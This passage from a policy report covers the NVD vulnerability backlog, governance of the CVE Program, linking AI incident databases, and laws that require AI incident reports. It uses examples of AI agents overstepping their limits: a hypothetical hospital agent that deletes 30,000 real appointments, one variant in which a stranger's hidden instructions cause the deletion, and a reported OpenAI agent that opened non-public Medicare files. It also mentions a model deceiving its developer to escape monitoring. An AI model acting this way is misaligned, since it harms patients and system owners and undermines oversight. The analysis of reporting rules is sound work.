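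That may not have been enough once volumes rose. At 500 new CVEs a day, if 62% were priority entries, about 9,300 would arrive each month. That is nearly three times what NIST completed in the spring, and the backlog would grow by almost 6,000 a month. But the share may have changed since June, because a surge in CVEs for obscure open-source libraries would add fewer priority entries than a surge in CVEs for browsers and operating systems.

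Bos also found that half of the completed analyses took less than 3 days and 18 hours in May, compared with 10 days and 15 hours in January. The true delays are longer, as Bos acknowledges, because these figures exclude entries still awaiting analysis.

Other rules still depend on NIST scoring every vulnerability. Bos reports that FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, requires providers to use NIST's CVSS score. Most new vulnerabilities now have no such score.

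### What a scanner does with an incomplete entry

Suppose a hospital runs version 2.3 of a program for searching documents. All versions before 2.4 have a flaw that should be rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity. The hospital's policy is to fix any flaw rated above 9 within a week.

If the NVD entry is complete, the scanner finds "document-search program, below 2.4" in the product list, compares it with the hospital's list of installed software and raises an alert. The score then sets the one-week deadline.

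If the product list is missing, a scanner that relies only on the NVD raises no alert, so the hospital gets the same clean result as a hospital that doesn't use the affected program. Some scanners also read product details from the CNA's original entry or from a commercial database and could still find the flaw, but the hospital may not know whether its scanner does this.

If only the score is missing, the scanner raises an alert but can't apply the hospital's policy. Depending on its design, it might rank the flaw last, treat it as urgent or use the CNA's score. Using the CNA's score is the most sensible option, and NIST's policy depends on scanners doing so. A missing score is less dangerous than a missing product list because a technician can at least see that something needs checking.

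Until a late analysis arrives, it has the same effect as a missing one. Cornelißen cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that 88% of attacks using public exploit code began within 48 hours of the code's release. If the code comes out on the same day as the CVE, an analysis that takes almost four days will often be too late.

### Which AI software NIST leaves out

The 2021 order describes critical software as software that performs functions critical to trust, such as those needing elevated privileges or direct access to computing resources. None of the three criteria mentions AI, so an AI product qualifies only if it meets one of them for another reason. The following answers are inferences from the criteria, not NIST's decisions.

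| Software | Priority? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A major browser with a built-in AI assistant | Yes | Federal agencies use the major browsers |
| An AI security tool with full control of a computer | Yes | It needs elevated privileges |
| Software that runs AI models on a company's server | Unclear | It uses computing resources directly, but NIST may not count it as critical |
| A new open-source library for building AI agents | Probably not | NIST may not know of any agency that uses it |
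| A furniture shop's chatbot | No | It is neither critical nor in federal use |
| MONAI Label, for annotating medical images | Yes, at the latest since November 2026 | CISA added it to the KEV catalog |

New AI software is therefore at a disadvantage. Thousands of start-ups can adopt a library before any federal agency installs it, and until then NIST will probably not schedule its vulnerabilities for analysis. Once attackers exploit one of them, as happened with MONAI Label, that vulnerability would qualify, but the others would not. Users can email NIST to request analysis of the others if they know the entries exist.

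The criteria are still defensible, because NIST can't analyse everything and a flaw in an operating system usually endangers more people than one in a start-up's library. NIST could reduce the gap by adding to the criteria very widely downloaded AI libraries, or agents that can run commands on a user's computer.

### How much of the growth comes from AI

AI tools find many vulnerabilities. Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude models to find and fix 271 bugs for a single release of its Firefox browser. In July 2026, Google fixed 433 flaws in one update of its Chrome browser, compared with 11 in a similar update a year earlier. Google had found 401 of the 433 itself. Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in the same month, up from 309.

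But in the first months of 2026, a change in record-keeping had a larger effect. Gamblin found that GitHub issued 4,313 CVEs from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier, and that this increase made up more than half of the growth. GitHub had hired more people to check advisories and was assigning CVE numbers to old advisories that had never had them. VulnCheck, which assigns numbers to vulnerabilities that no other CNA has claimed, issued 837 CVEs, up from 26. These entries added to NIST's queue even when the vulnerabilities were old.

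Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* also argues against attributing the growth simply to AI. Only 24 of the 100 most active CNAs had recently sped up, and the overall growth rate had already increased in October 2022, before AI tools could have had much effect.

By November, VulnCheck's Josh Bressers was attributing "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI, according to Cornelißen. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 CVEs, or about 0.5% of the year's total. Both claims can be true because many researchers and companies use AI tools, and a CVE entry needn't mention them. Chrome's entries, for instance, name Google as the finder. The 0.5% is therefore far too low an estimate of AI's share, but no published count supports Bressers's "majority". VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data and itself contributed to the growth.

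The cause most likely changed during the year. Record-keeping explains much of the growth up to April, while AI tools probably explain more of the doubling between January and August. Nobody can give a reliable percentage for each cause until CNAs record how each flaw was found.

AI tools may also have found many more flaws than the CVE list shows. Anthropic said in May that Claude had produced 23,019 findings. The Next Web reports that VulnCheck later checked Anthropic's public list and found that 126 of its 1,611 entries had become published CVEs. Some of the remaining findings may be duplicates or mistakes. Others may be waiting for a person to confirm and fix them, in which case they will reach NIST later.

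Software developers therefore have their own queues. Since 26 October, the curl project has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public posts, so that more people can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of the reports it received in recent years were below high severity.

### Automating the analysis

In August 2026, NIST asked the public how the NVD should use AI and automation. The request had 30 questions and a deadline of 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). NIST had already told the Inspector General's office that it was exploring automated severity scoring.

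*Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, proposes that software find duplicates and missing details and check the data that vendors submit, while experts handle disputed or complicated cases. The report says that the Inspector General's office expected a backlog of 60,000 by the end of 2026, but the office's figure was for new vulnerabilities during the year, so the need is less precisely known than it suggests.

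Automation might help, depending on its error rate, but there is little evidence on that. The Inspector General's trial of an AI model and the test by Zhang and colleagues both concern severity scores, which are matters of judgement. Scanners need product lists most, and there seems to be no published error rate for lists generated automatically.

An invented example shows what such a figure would have to cover. Suppose software writes product lists for 100,000 entries and gets 95% right, leaving 5,000 wrong. Suppose it also marks the 20,000 lists it rates least likely to be correct, and these include 4,000 of the wrong ones. Analysts could check the marked lists and correct those 4,000 with less than half the work NIST did in 2025, leaving 1,000 wrong lists. Under the current policy, if the spring's proportions held, about 38,000 of the 100,000 entries would have no list from NIST.

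The plan fails if the software reports the same confidence when it is wrong as when it is right. Analysts would then catch only about a fifth of the mistakes, and 4,000 would remain. The type of mistake also matters, because wrongly listing the hospital's version 2.3 wastes an hour of a technician's time, while wrongly omitting it leads the scanner to treat the hospital as safe. An omission can be worse than a blank entry, since a careful security team may look into a blank but has no reason to doubt a list that appears complete. A useful test would therefore count the two kinds of mistake separately, on a random sample that analysts had checked without seeing the software's answers.

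NIST could also get more product lists without AI. Vendors know which versions of their products are affected, but even large vendors have had trouble with NIST's naming format, so analysts have had to redo the vendors' lists. To add a product to NIST's dictionary of names, vendors must send an email, which an analyst processes by hand. NIST is building a tool that would let vendors submit names in the right format. The tool wouldn't help much with abandoned software or uncooperative vendors, but it would give analysts more time for those cases.

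## One central authority or several

NIST's backlog caused so much trouble because many organisations relied on a single source for vulnerability data. Spreading the work across several sources would reduce that risk, but it could leave one flaw with several names and conflicting descriptions. Handling a flaw involves four jobs that people often discuss as one, and the better arrangement depends on the job.

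| Job | The question it answers | Who does it for ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Which flaw do we mean? | CNAs, under the CVE Program's rules |
| Describing | What is wrong, and in which products? | CNAs first, then NIST, CISA and others |
| Scoring | How bad could an attack be? | CNAs, security companies and sometimes NIST |
| Ranking | What should this organisation fix first? | Each organisation, with help from lists such as the KEV catalog |

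### Why names need a root

The argument for a single authority is that people need shared names to coordinate, shared names require a rule against duplicates, and such a rule requires a *root*, an organisation at the top that decides who may issue names.

Attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint software in 2025 show why shared names matter. The attacks involved four CVEs, according to Chris Butera of CISA (The Record, 2025). An administrator who hears that "the SharePoint flaw" has a fix needs the CVE numbers to check which of the four it repairs.

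Databases could instead keep their own names and translate between them. Six databases would need 15 translation tables if each pair had its own, but only six if every database linked its entries to a common list, which would then supply the shared names.

Shared identifiers are less useful when the same flaw has several. The CVE Program limits duplicates by giving one CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) the first chance to number a flaw. Another option is to let everyone assign numbers and link the duplicates later. With 100,000 flaws a year and a 2% duplication rate, somebody would have to find about 2,000 surplus numbers, which is manageable. If three separate schemes each numbered every flaw, there would be 200,000 surplus numbers.

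A root is necessary, but it can be very small. GCVE, a decentralised scheme that Luxembourg's computer incident response centre started in 2025, gives each participating organisation its own number, which forms part of every identifier the organisation issues. This prevents two organisations from issuing the same identifier by accident. Somebody still has to keep the directory of participants, but participants don't need approval for their entries. The drawback is that two participants can assign different identifiers to the same flaw, and neither has to withdraw its own.

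The three premises therefore support having one directory of who may issue numbers and some way to deal with duplicates. They don't show who should run the directory. Andersen, in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, argues that defenders need "the same map", so CISA should lead the programme. But a non-profit or a group of governments could also maintain a shared directory. The root doesn't need to assign the numbers itself either. CISA's strategy for the programme (2025) counted more than 460 CNAs, the organisations authorised to assign them.

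### Whether the argument extends to the other jobs

Two hospitals that agree on which flaw they mean can coordinate its repair even if one scores it 6.5 and the other 9.8. Unlike a second name, a second score can add information if readers know who gave it. Scoring therefore doesn't need a rule against duplicates or a central authority to enforce one.

An exception is a contract or regulation that ties a deadline to a score, because both sides must know which score counts. A rule that accepts only NIST's score, like FedRAMP's, stops working when NIST doesn't provide one. The rule could instead rank the sources, for example by using NIST's score if it exists and the CNA's otherwise.

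Ranking flaws is the job least suited to a central authority, because a flaw that is urgent for the shop with the refund agent can be trivial for the museum. A central body can still supply evidence that everyone needs, as CISA does with the KEV catalog. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes an initiative called Gold Eagle that goes further and decides which findings need immediate action. This advice could save a company a lot of work, but the company still has to consider which of its own machines are exposed.

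Describing a flaw is a mixed case. Version 2.3 of a program either contains the faulty code or doesn't, so contradictory descriptions can't both be correct. But different parties know different facts. The author of a software library knows which versions have the flaw, while the maker of a product that includes the library knows whether the product ever runs the faulty code.

In 2026 the CVE Program tested a way to combine this knowledge. Its pilot, planned for April to July, let suppliers add data to other organisations' CVE entries (CVE Program, *CVE Announce*, 2026). For instance, a maker of hospital pumps could state that its pumps contain a vulnerable library but never use the faulty function, so a hospital could keep using the pumps. The programme had no general policy on added data, but it planned to test other kinds, including enrichment like CISA's.

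To avoid an expensive recall, a supplier might wrongly claim that its product is safe. Keeping suppliers out wouldn't solve this, because a central analyst would rarely have the pump's code and would have to ask the supplier anyway. It would be better to label the claim as the supplier's own and let others add contrary evidence.

### What a central scorer offers

Coordination doesn't require a single scorer, but a single scorer's consistency is still useful. For example, one vendor may have a flaw that deserves a 7 and another a flaw that deserves an 8. If the first vendor always scores a point too high and the second a point too low, the flaws get an 8 and a 7, and a customer of both will fix them in the wrong order. A single scorer who is always a point too high would give them an 8 and a 9, which preserves the order.

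This advantage comes from having the same scorer look at every flaw, so other organisations can keep scoring too. But two organisations that each scored everything would need about twice as many analysts as one, and NIST already can't keep up.

Small organisations also need a default score. A dental practice with no security staff won't compare five scores for each flaw, so the maker of its software has to choose one. The maker can do this without hiding the others. Most customers will probably never change the default, but if a second score is visible, a researcher or a larger customer can notice that the two differ and ask for a correction.

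The other advantage is independence from vendors. CISA argues that software companies must choose between warning their customers and avoiding the economic or reputational harm of disclosure. It is unclear whether vendors score their own flaws too low, but customers can't easily tell whether a low score is honest. An independent second score from a government, university or non-profit would help. Governments also have conflicts of interest, because an intelligence service may want to exploit a flaw that a public entry would help everyone fix.

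### The near-lapse of April 2025

MITRE runs the CVE programme under a contract that CISA pays for. In April 2025, CISA extended the contract only a day before it was due to expire, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* reports that the extension lasted 11 months, to March 2026. The programme has continued since then, but CVE Board member Tod Beardsley still describes its funding as year-to-year in an article for runZero (2026).

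O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* that many experts criticised the CVE programme as a single point of failure. The existing entries would probably have survived a lapse in the programme, because they are public and anyone can copy them. Numbering new flaws would have been harder, because no other organisation had clear authority to decide who could do it.

Congress had known about the funding problem for years. HSToday's *House Energy Committee Leaders Urge DHS to Reform Critical Cybersecurity Database* describes an earlier recommendation that the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, replace contract-based funding with dedicated funding.

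During the scare, members of the CVE Board announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit that could take over (Security Boulevard, *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’*, 2025). Alrich (2025), in *CISA vision for the CVE program*, claimed that donors, including some governments, had committed enough to pay for the full MITRE contract. He was apparently referring to the Foundation, and the claim is unconfirmed. A foundation with many donors would end the dependence on one government, but everyone would still depend on one organisation.

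The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, supports CISA's plans but wants more governments to help fund and govern the programme. CISA replies that alternative models can be unstable and give large contributors too much influence.

Simple arithmetic partly supports CISA. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of withdrawing each year, independently of the others. With one funder, the chance of a shortfall is 5%. With three funders who each pay a third of a budget with no slack, it rises to about 14% (1 − 0.95³), because losing any of them causes a shortfall. But if the programme could keep numbering flaws on a third of its budget, numbering would stop only if all three withdrew, a 1 in 8,000 chance.

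Extra funders therefore help most when the essential work is cheap. That is a good reason to budget for naming separately from scoring and other enrichment, which need far more analysts.

### CISA's plans for the programme

In its September 2025 strategy, CISA proposed moving the programme from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era". It opposed privatisation and promised to keep the data free, broaden the advisory board, speed up automation and consider other sources of funding.

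CISA also reported progress on quality. Of the CNAs that had published an entry in the previous six months, 79.9% included severity scores and weakness types, up 9.4 percentage points from a year earlier. This is a share of organisations, not entries. If 80 small CNAs each published ten complete entries and 20 large ones each published 1,000 incomplete entries, the figure would be 80%, but fewer than 4% of the entries would be complete. The figure also does not cover product lists.

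A year later, CISA published *The CVE Program: Establishing a Quality Era Framework*. As SC Media describes it, the framework divides quality into governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of entries. It suggests measures for each, such as how reliably the systems run and what share of entries meet defined criteria. Another measure is how often entries need correction after publication, which is hard to interpret because a high rate could mean that CNAs are careless or that they diligently fix their mistakes.

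Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, points out that the framework sets no targets or deadlines. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, quotes two other critics. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said that many of the suggested measures could already be calculated but aren't shared publicly. Alrich, who leads a group working on software identifiers, said that nothing in the framework would affect the programme's most important problem, which is that a large and growing share of new entries lack a machine-readable name for the affected software.

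Alrich's criticism is the more serious one for organisations that rely on scanners, since better governance may take years to produce better entries.

Some experts also doubt that CISA should remain in charge after its budget cuts. SC Media cites reports that CISA laid off more than a thousand staff and lost nearly $500 million in 2025, although in September 2026 it was preparing to hire 250 people. CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik, however, told a conference in August that the programme "will find a way to scale", according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*.

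### The proposal to put CVE under CISA by law

Amendment 812, a proposed addition to the annual US defence bill, would give CISA formal control of the programme. The table is based on Beardsley's account of the amendment.

| | In mid-2026 | Under the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | MITRE, with CISA as sponsor | CISA |
| CVE Board | 21 full members and three liaisons | At most 15 members |
| CISA's power over the Board | Three of the 24 seats | Its director appoints all rotating members |
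| Funding | Year to year | Money remains available until spent, and foreign contributions are welcome |

CISA's director would appoint a majority of a full board, at least eight of its 15 members, because no more than seven would have permanent seats. But the director would have to consider outside recommendations and could dismiss members only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and at least five initial members would have to come from the existing Board.

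Beardsley, who used to work at CISA, likes much of the amendment. He wants a Board that can make the operator improve its website and demand better data. He also worries that other countries will set up their own numbering systems if CVE officially belongs to the US government, though he notes that these countries cooperate happily with NASA. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because a numbering system is much cheaper to start than a space agency.

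The funding provision would stop money from expiring at the end of a fiscal year, but Congress would still have to provide the money. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials fear rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt.

The amendment hadn't become law by early November 2026. The House Rules Committee cleared it for debate on 29 June, but the House rejected the rule for that debate the next day. On 22 July, the House passed a version of the defence bill by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. It is unclear whether that version included the CVE amendment.

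The Senate's draft didn't mention CVE when Beardsley wrote, so negotiators might still have to decide whether to include it. The bill was apparently still open on 2 November, when industry groups were asking Congress to use it to renew a separate law on sharing cyber threat information (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

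### A global catalogue with national services

The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes separating the naming of vulnerabilities from other services. A Global Vulnerability Catalog, which non-US governments would help run, would succeed the CVE programme and keep its existing numbers. National or regional programmes would use the catalogue's identifiers and provide the other services their users need.

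The EU Vulnerability Database, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, already works partly in this way. It has its own numbers but builds on CVE identifiers, so a European company can use it and still discuss a flaw with an American supplier. It is a second source of information about flaws, but not yet a replacement for the shared identifiers. If the CVE programme stopped, the EU could keep numbering flaws, but its numbers would become shared identifiers only if other databases agreed to use them.

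The Institute's plan fits the argument for a root better than Amendment 812 does, because it centralises only the names and basic entries. The plan leaves some difficult decisions to the new governing body, such as whether a flaw with no fix is "actionable" and so belongs in the catalogue.

The cost is also hard to estimate, because the CVE programme's annual budget isn't public. The Institute suggests that CISA consider publishing more about the budget and the status of the programme's intellectual property. Any organisation that might take over or share the work would need this information.

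### What AI databases could share

AIID, the OECD's monitor (AIM), AIAAIC and AVID already collect reports separately, which brings in local knowledge and makes disagreements visible. They lack a shared identifier, which a common layer could supply without requiring them to agree on scores or categories.

GCVE's design would suit AI incident databases better than CVE's. CVE counts two flaws separately if a developer can fix them independently, but that test doesn't work for events such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Each database could therefore keep its own entries and link to matching ones elsewhere. An editor could remove a wrong link without having to separate two merged records.

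A minimal entry might look like this for the ChatGPT leak of March 2023. The prefix "2" is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 2-516: "2" for AIID, "516" for its own incident number |
| Kind | Incident |
| Description | ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations |
| Date | 20 March 2023 |
| System and developer | ChatGPT, OpenAI |
| Links | Flaw behind the incident: CVE-2023-28858; added by an AIID editor |
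| Source | OpenAI's report on the outage |
| Status | Current (other options: merged, withdrawn) |

The link would take a reader from AIID's record, which doesn't list redis-py, to the technical entry that does. The layer would have separate link types for "same event", "part of" and "flaw behind the incident", because treating them all as duplicates would distort the counts.

Matching the existing entries would take a manageable amount of work. Comparing each of AIID's nearly 1,700 incidents with all of AIM's roughly 17,600 entries would mean checking about 30 million pairs. If software suggested the three most likely matches for each AIID incident, people would have to check only about 5,100 pairs. At five minutes each, that is about 425 hours, or less than three months for one full-time editor. Russo and colleagues' matching software worked well within AIID, but it would need to be tested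 separately on matches between databases. The OECD would also need to give AIM's entries ID numbers that stay the same when its software regroups the news.

Several organisations could run the layer, each with a drawback:

- The CVE Program has the most experience with identifiers, but its rules would exclude a biased hiring model.
- NIST would run a voluntary programme for collecting and tracking AI flaws under a bill before Congress, according to House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333*. It would have to consult CISA. This could bring steady support, but it would tie the layer to one government and to an agency that already has a backlog.
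- The OECD has members in many countries and already runs AIM. Other databases might fear that it would favour its own definitions.
- The Responsible AI Collaborative, which maintains AIID, has editors who know the material but very little money.

The most practical choice is probably for the databases to govern the layer jointly, with the OECD hosting the directory. Each database would hold a full copy of the directory and the links. This arrangement requires less than the federation McGregor hoped for, because companies wouldn't have to open their private records, but it would leave out failures known only to companies. If the OECD withdrew, the databases could keep issuing identifiers under their own prefixes while they looked for another host.

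## Reports that governments require or collect

A government can order a company to report failures that only the company knows about, which public databases can't record. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require such reports. In early December 2026, two of the five reporting duties in this table still had no practical effect.

| Duty | Who reports | What triggers it | To whom | How fast | Does the public see it? |
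|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | A national market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | No |
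| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Makers of software and connected devices | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, with more detail within 72 | Not the report, but the maker must warn affected users |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Only an anonymised yearly summary |
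| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Much the same as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Only the office's yearly reports |

The AI Act's two duties use the same definition of a serious incident. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), it is an incident that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

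California's law sets a higher bar and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

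Bieringer and colleagues point out that the AI Act defines reportable incidents by their harm rather than their security causes. A company that finds a dangerous flaw before anyone gets hurt therefore has nothing to report. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires a report when someone attacks a flaw, even if the attack does no serious damage.

### What is in force

Sources differ on when Article 73 starts. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the original date, 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives two later dates: 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

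The confusion comes from a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postpones three sections of the AI Act, including the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Article 73 is in a different chapter and isn't named in the changes to the start dates. Read alone, the article has applied since August. But until the classification rules apply, it is unclear who must follow it. The Omnibus also exempts most systems already on the market when those rules start, unless their makers significantly change the design. The Latvian reading is therefore more convincing in practice.

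Companies have also had to prepare without final guidance. Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) did not appear until 26 September and contained only a draft. Latvijas Banka still describes the guidance as a draft.

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* confirms. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026, fifteen months before most of that law's other requirements apply. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

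### The code of practice for large models

Article 55 gives no number of days. The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
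- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations

For a death or a disruption, a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough. The company then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It can combine similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest one.

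Signatories also have to look for incidents. They monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These sources can reveal failures that the developer's own logs don't show. A company that hasn't signed still has to report "without undue delay", but it has more room to argue about what that means.

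### A hospital loses its appointments

Suppose a hospital in Belgium uses an AI agent to manage its appointments. A small Belgian company sells the agent, which runs on an American developer's frontier model. A clerk asks the agent to remove duplicate bookings, and it deletes 30,000 real ones. The hospital restores most of them from a backup within three days, but some patients miss treatment.

The table gives a probable answer under each law, assuming that Article 73 and the RAISE Act already apply. The second and third columns change one fact each.

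| Duty | Data deleted by mistake | A patient dies after missing treatment | A stranger's hidden instructions caused the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No, because booking appointments isn't a listed high-risk use | No, unless the agent also ranks emergency patients; then 10 days | No |
| Article 55 | Only if a missed treatment seriously harmed someone; then 15 days | Yes, 10 days | Possibly, as a cybersecurity breach; 5 days |
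| Cyber Resilience Act | Possibly, as a severe incident; 24 hours | No change | Yes, if the agent is a covered product; 24 hours |
| SB 53 | No | Possibly, if this counts as loss of control; 15 days | No |
| RAISE Act | No | Possibly; 72 hours | No |

The first column contains no clear "yes", although thousands of patients have lost their appointments. The backup helps the hospital but also makes a report less likely, because the disruption is no longer irreversible. Authorities may also disagree about whether an incident is serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the difficulty of judging the "serious" threshold uniformly as a key problem. If a cancer scan takes place three weeks late, for example, one authority could call the delay serious harm to health, while another could wait to see whether the tumour has grown.

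The hospital itself would probably have to report under two older laws that don't mention AI. Accidental loss of patient data can be a breach under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which normally allows 72 hours to report it. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, covers many hospitals and requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. These reports would go to different authorities, and neither law requires the hospital to explain why the agent misunderstood the clerk.

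If the agent did rank emergency patients, Article 73 would require the company that sells it to report a serious incident. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the hospital must report instead if it can't reach the company, for instance because the company hasn't answered within 24 hours. The company's deadline runs from when it learns of the incident. If a patient died three weeks after the deletion, the company would have up to ten days from learning of the death to report it, but would have to report sooner if it already suspected a link.

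The company would probably want to repair the agent at once, but the European Commission's *Article 73* requires it to tell the authorities before any investigation that would alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. It can send a short, incomplete report first and the rest later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

Other exceptions narrow the duty further. If the agent counted as a medical device, Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The draft guidance proposes the same limit for sectors with equivalent rules, such as critical infrastructure under NIS2, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. This avoids duplicate reports, but the authority responsible for AI may hear about a discriminatory agent and not about one that deletes data, unless the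 other authorities pass their reports on.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI knew about the incident, so a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident couldn't have shortened that part of the delay. The rest lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out.

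Article 55 comes closest to covering the second part. If the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the code's five-day limit would have required a report to the AI Office in Brussels by 5 September at the latest. But it is doubtful that opening files in Australia meets the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Article 55 also does not require the company to tell the owner of the files.

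The other duties would have helped even less. SB 53 would have required a report only if the incident had involved an injury, a catastrophe or dangerous deception of OpenAI itself. The RAISE Act wasn't in force, and the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began one day after OpenAI told the government. That duty also concerns the security of a company's own product, not a break-in by the product into other systems.

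Australia also has a data breach law, but it places the duty to report on the organisation that holds the personal information. If the files contained personal information, that organisation was probably the government agency, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

A more useful rule would require developers to check their agents' logs regularly for access to non-public systems and, if they find any, to tell the system's owner within a fixed time. With a check every two weeks and a 72-hour limit, Australia would have heard about the intrusion by 5 July, provided the check recognised it. The rule would need a sensible threshold, since agents visit huge numbers of websites and a page that someone forgot to protect may look public.

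### Mandatory or voluntary, confidential or public

The main argument for mandatory reporting is that companies have little reason to volunteer their most embarrassing failures. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and accountability among its aims, and both are harder to achieve if the worst cases go unreported. Voluntary reporting is better for near misses, which are too numerous and too vaguely defined for a legal duty to report them.

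US law requires airlines to report accidents, while pilots can choose to report smaller mistakes to NASA's confidential system. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. AI laws could offer a similar waiver to a developer that reports an agent's unauthorised access before anyone else discovers it. The waiver shouldn't cover deliberate violations, or developers could escape punishment for them by filing a report.

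Confidentiality affects how much a report can contain. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that voluntary public databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the text it generates while working through a task. In the hospital case, that text might show whether the agent misread "duplicate" or mistook the live database for a copy. It could also contain patients' names, so the hospital couldn't simply publish it.

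When reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator acted on them. California's anonymised summary may not help much, because there are so few frontier developers that readers may guess which company was involved from any detail about an incident. Without such detail, they will learn very little.

A better compromise would be to publish a short notice once the danger has passed, giving the system, the date and the kind of harm, and to keep the logs confidential. The notice could go straight into the public AI databases. While a flaw remains unfixed, its details should go only to those who can fix it or protect themselves from it.

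### One portal or many

In the hospital case, the company, the model's developer and the hospital might together have to file reports with five different bodies. Each body would receive part of the information, under its own deadline. A shared portal could send one report to all five, although filers would still have to answer questions specific to each law.

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer files a report once through a single reporting platform, which sends it at the same time to ENISA and to a national response team, usually the one in the country where the manufacturer is based. That team normally passes the report on to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold.

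The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. A prompt-injection flaw in an AI system may never have a complete fix, but a protective measure, such as requiring a person to approve each deletion the system attempts, would probably start the 14 days.

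A platform that holds reports of unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target. In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security experts objected that governments would hold a live list of such flaws, which intelligence agencies could misuse and intruders could steal. The final law lets the national team delay sharing a report for security reasons. Delays reduce the number of copies, but defenders in some countries learn about the flaw later.

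The platform covers only security problems, so it won't give regulators a picture of AI failures in general.

American plans rely more on voluntary sharing. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a clearinghouse led by the Department of Homeland Security that would circulate warnings about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Under the plan, agencies are also to share the AI vulnerabilities they know about with companies where appropriate, but companies have no deadline for reporting anything. Members may share technical details more freely with such a centre than with a regulator, but they can also choose not to report problems they want to hide.

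### Do mandatory reports fill up with trivia?

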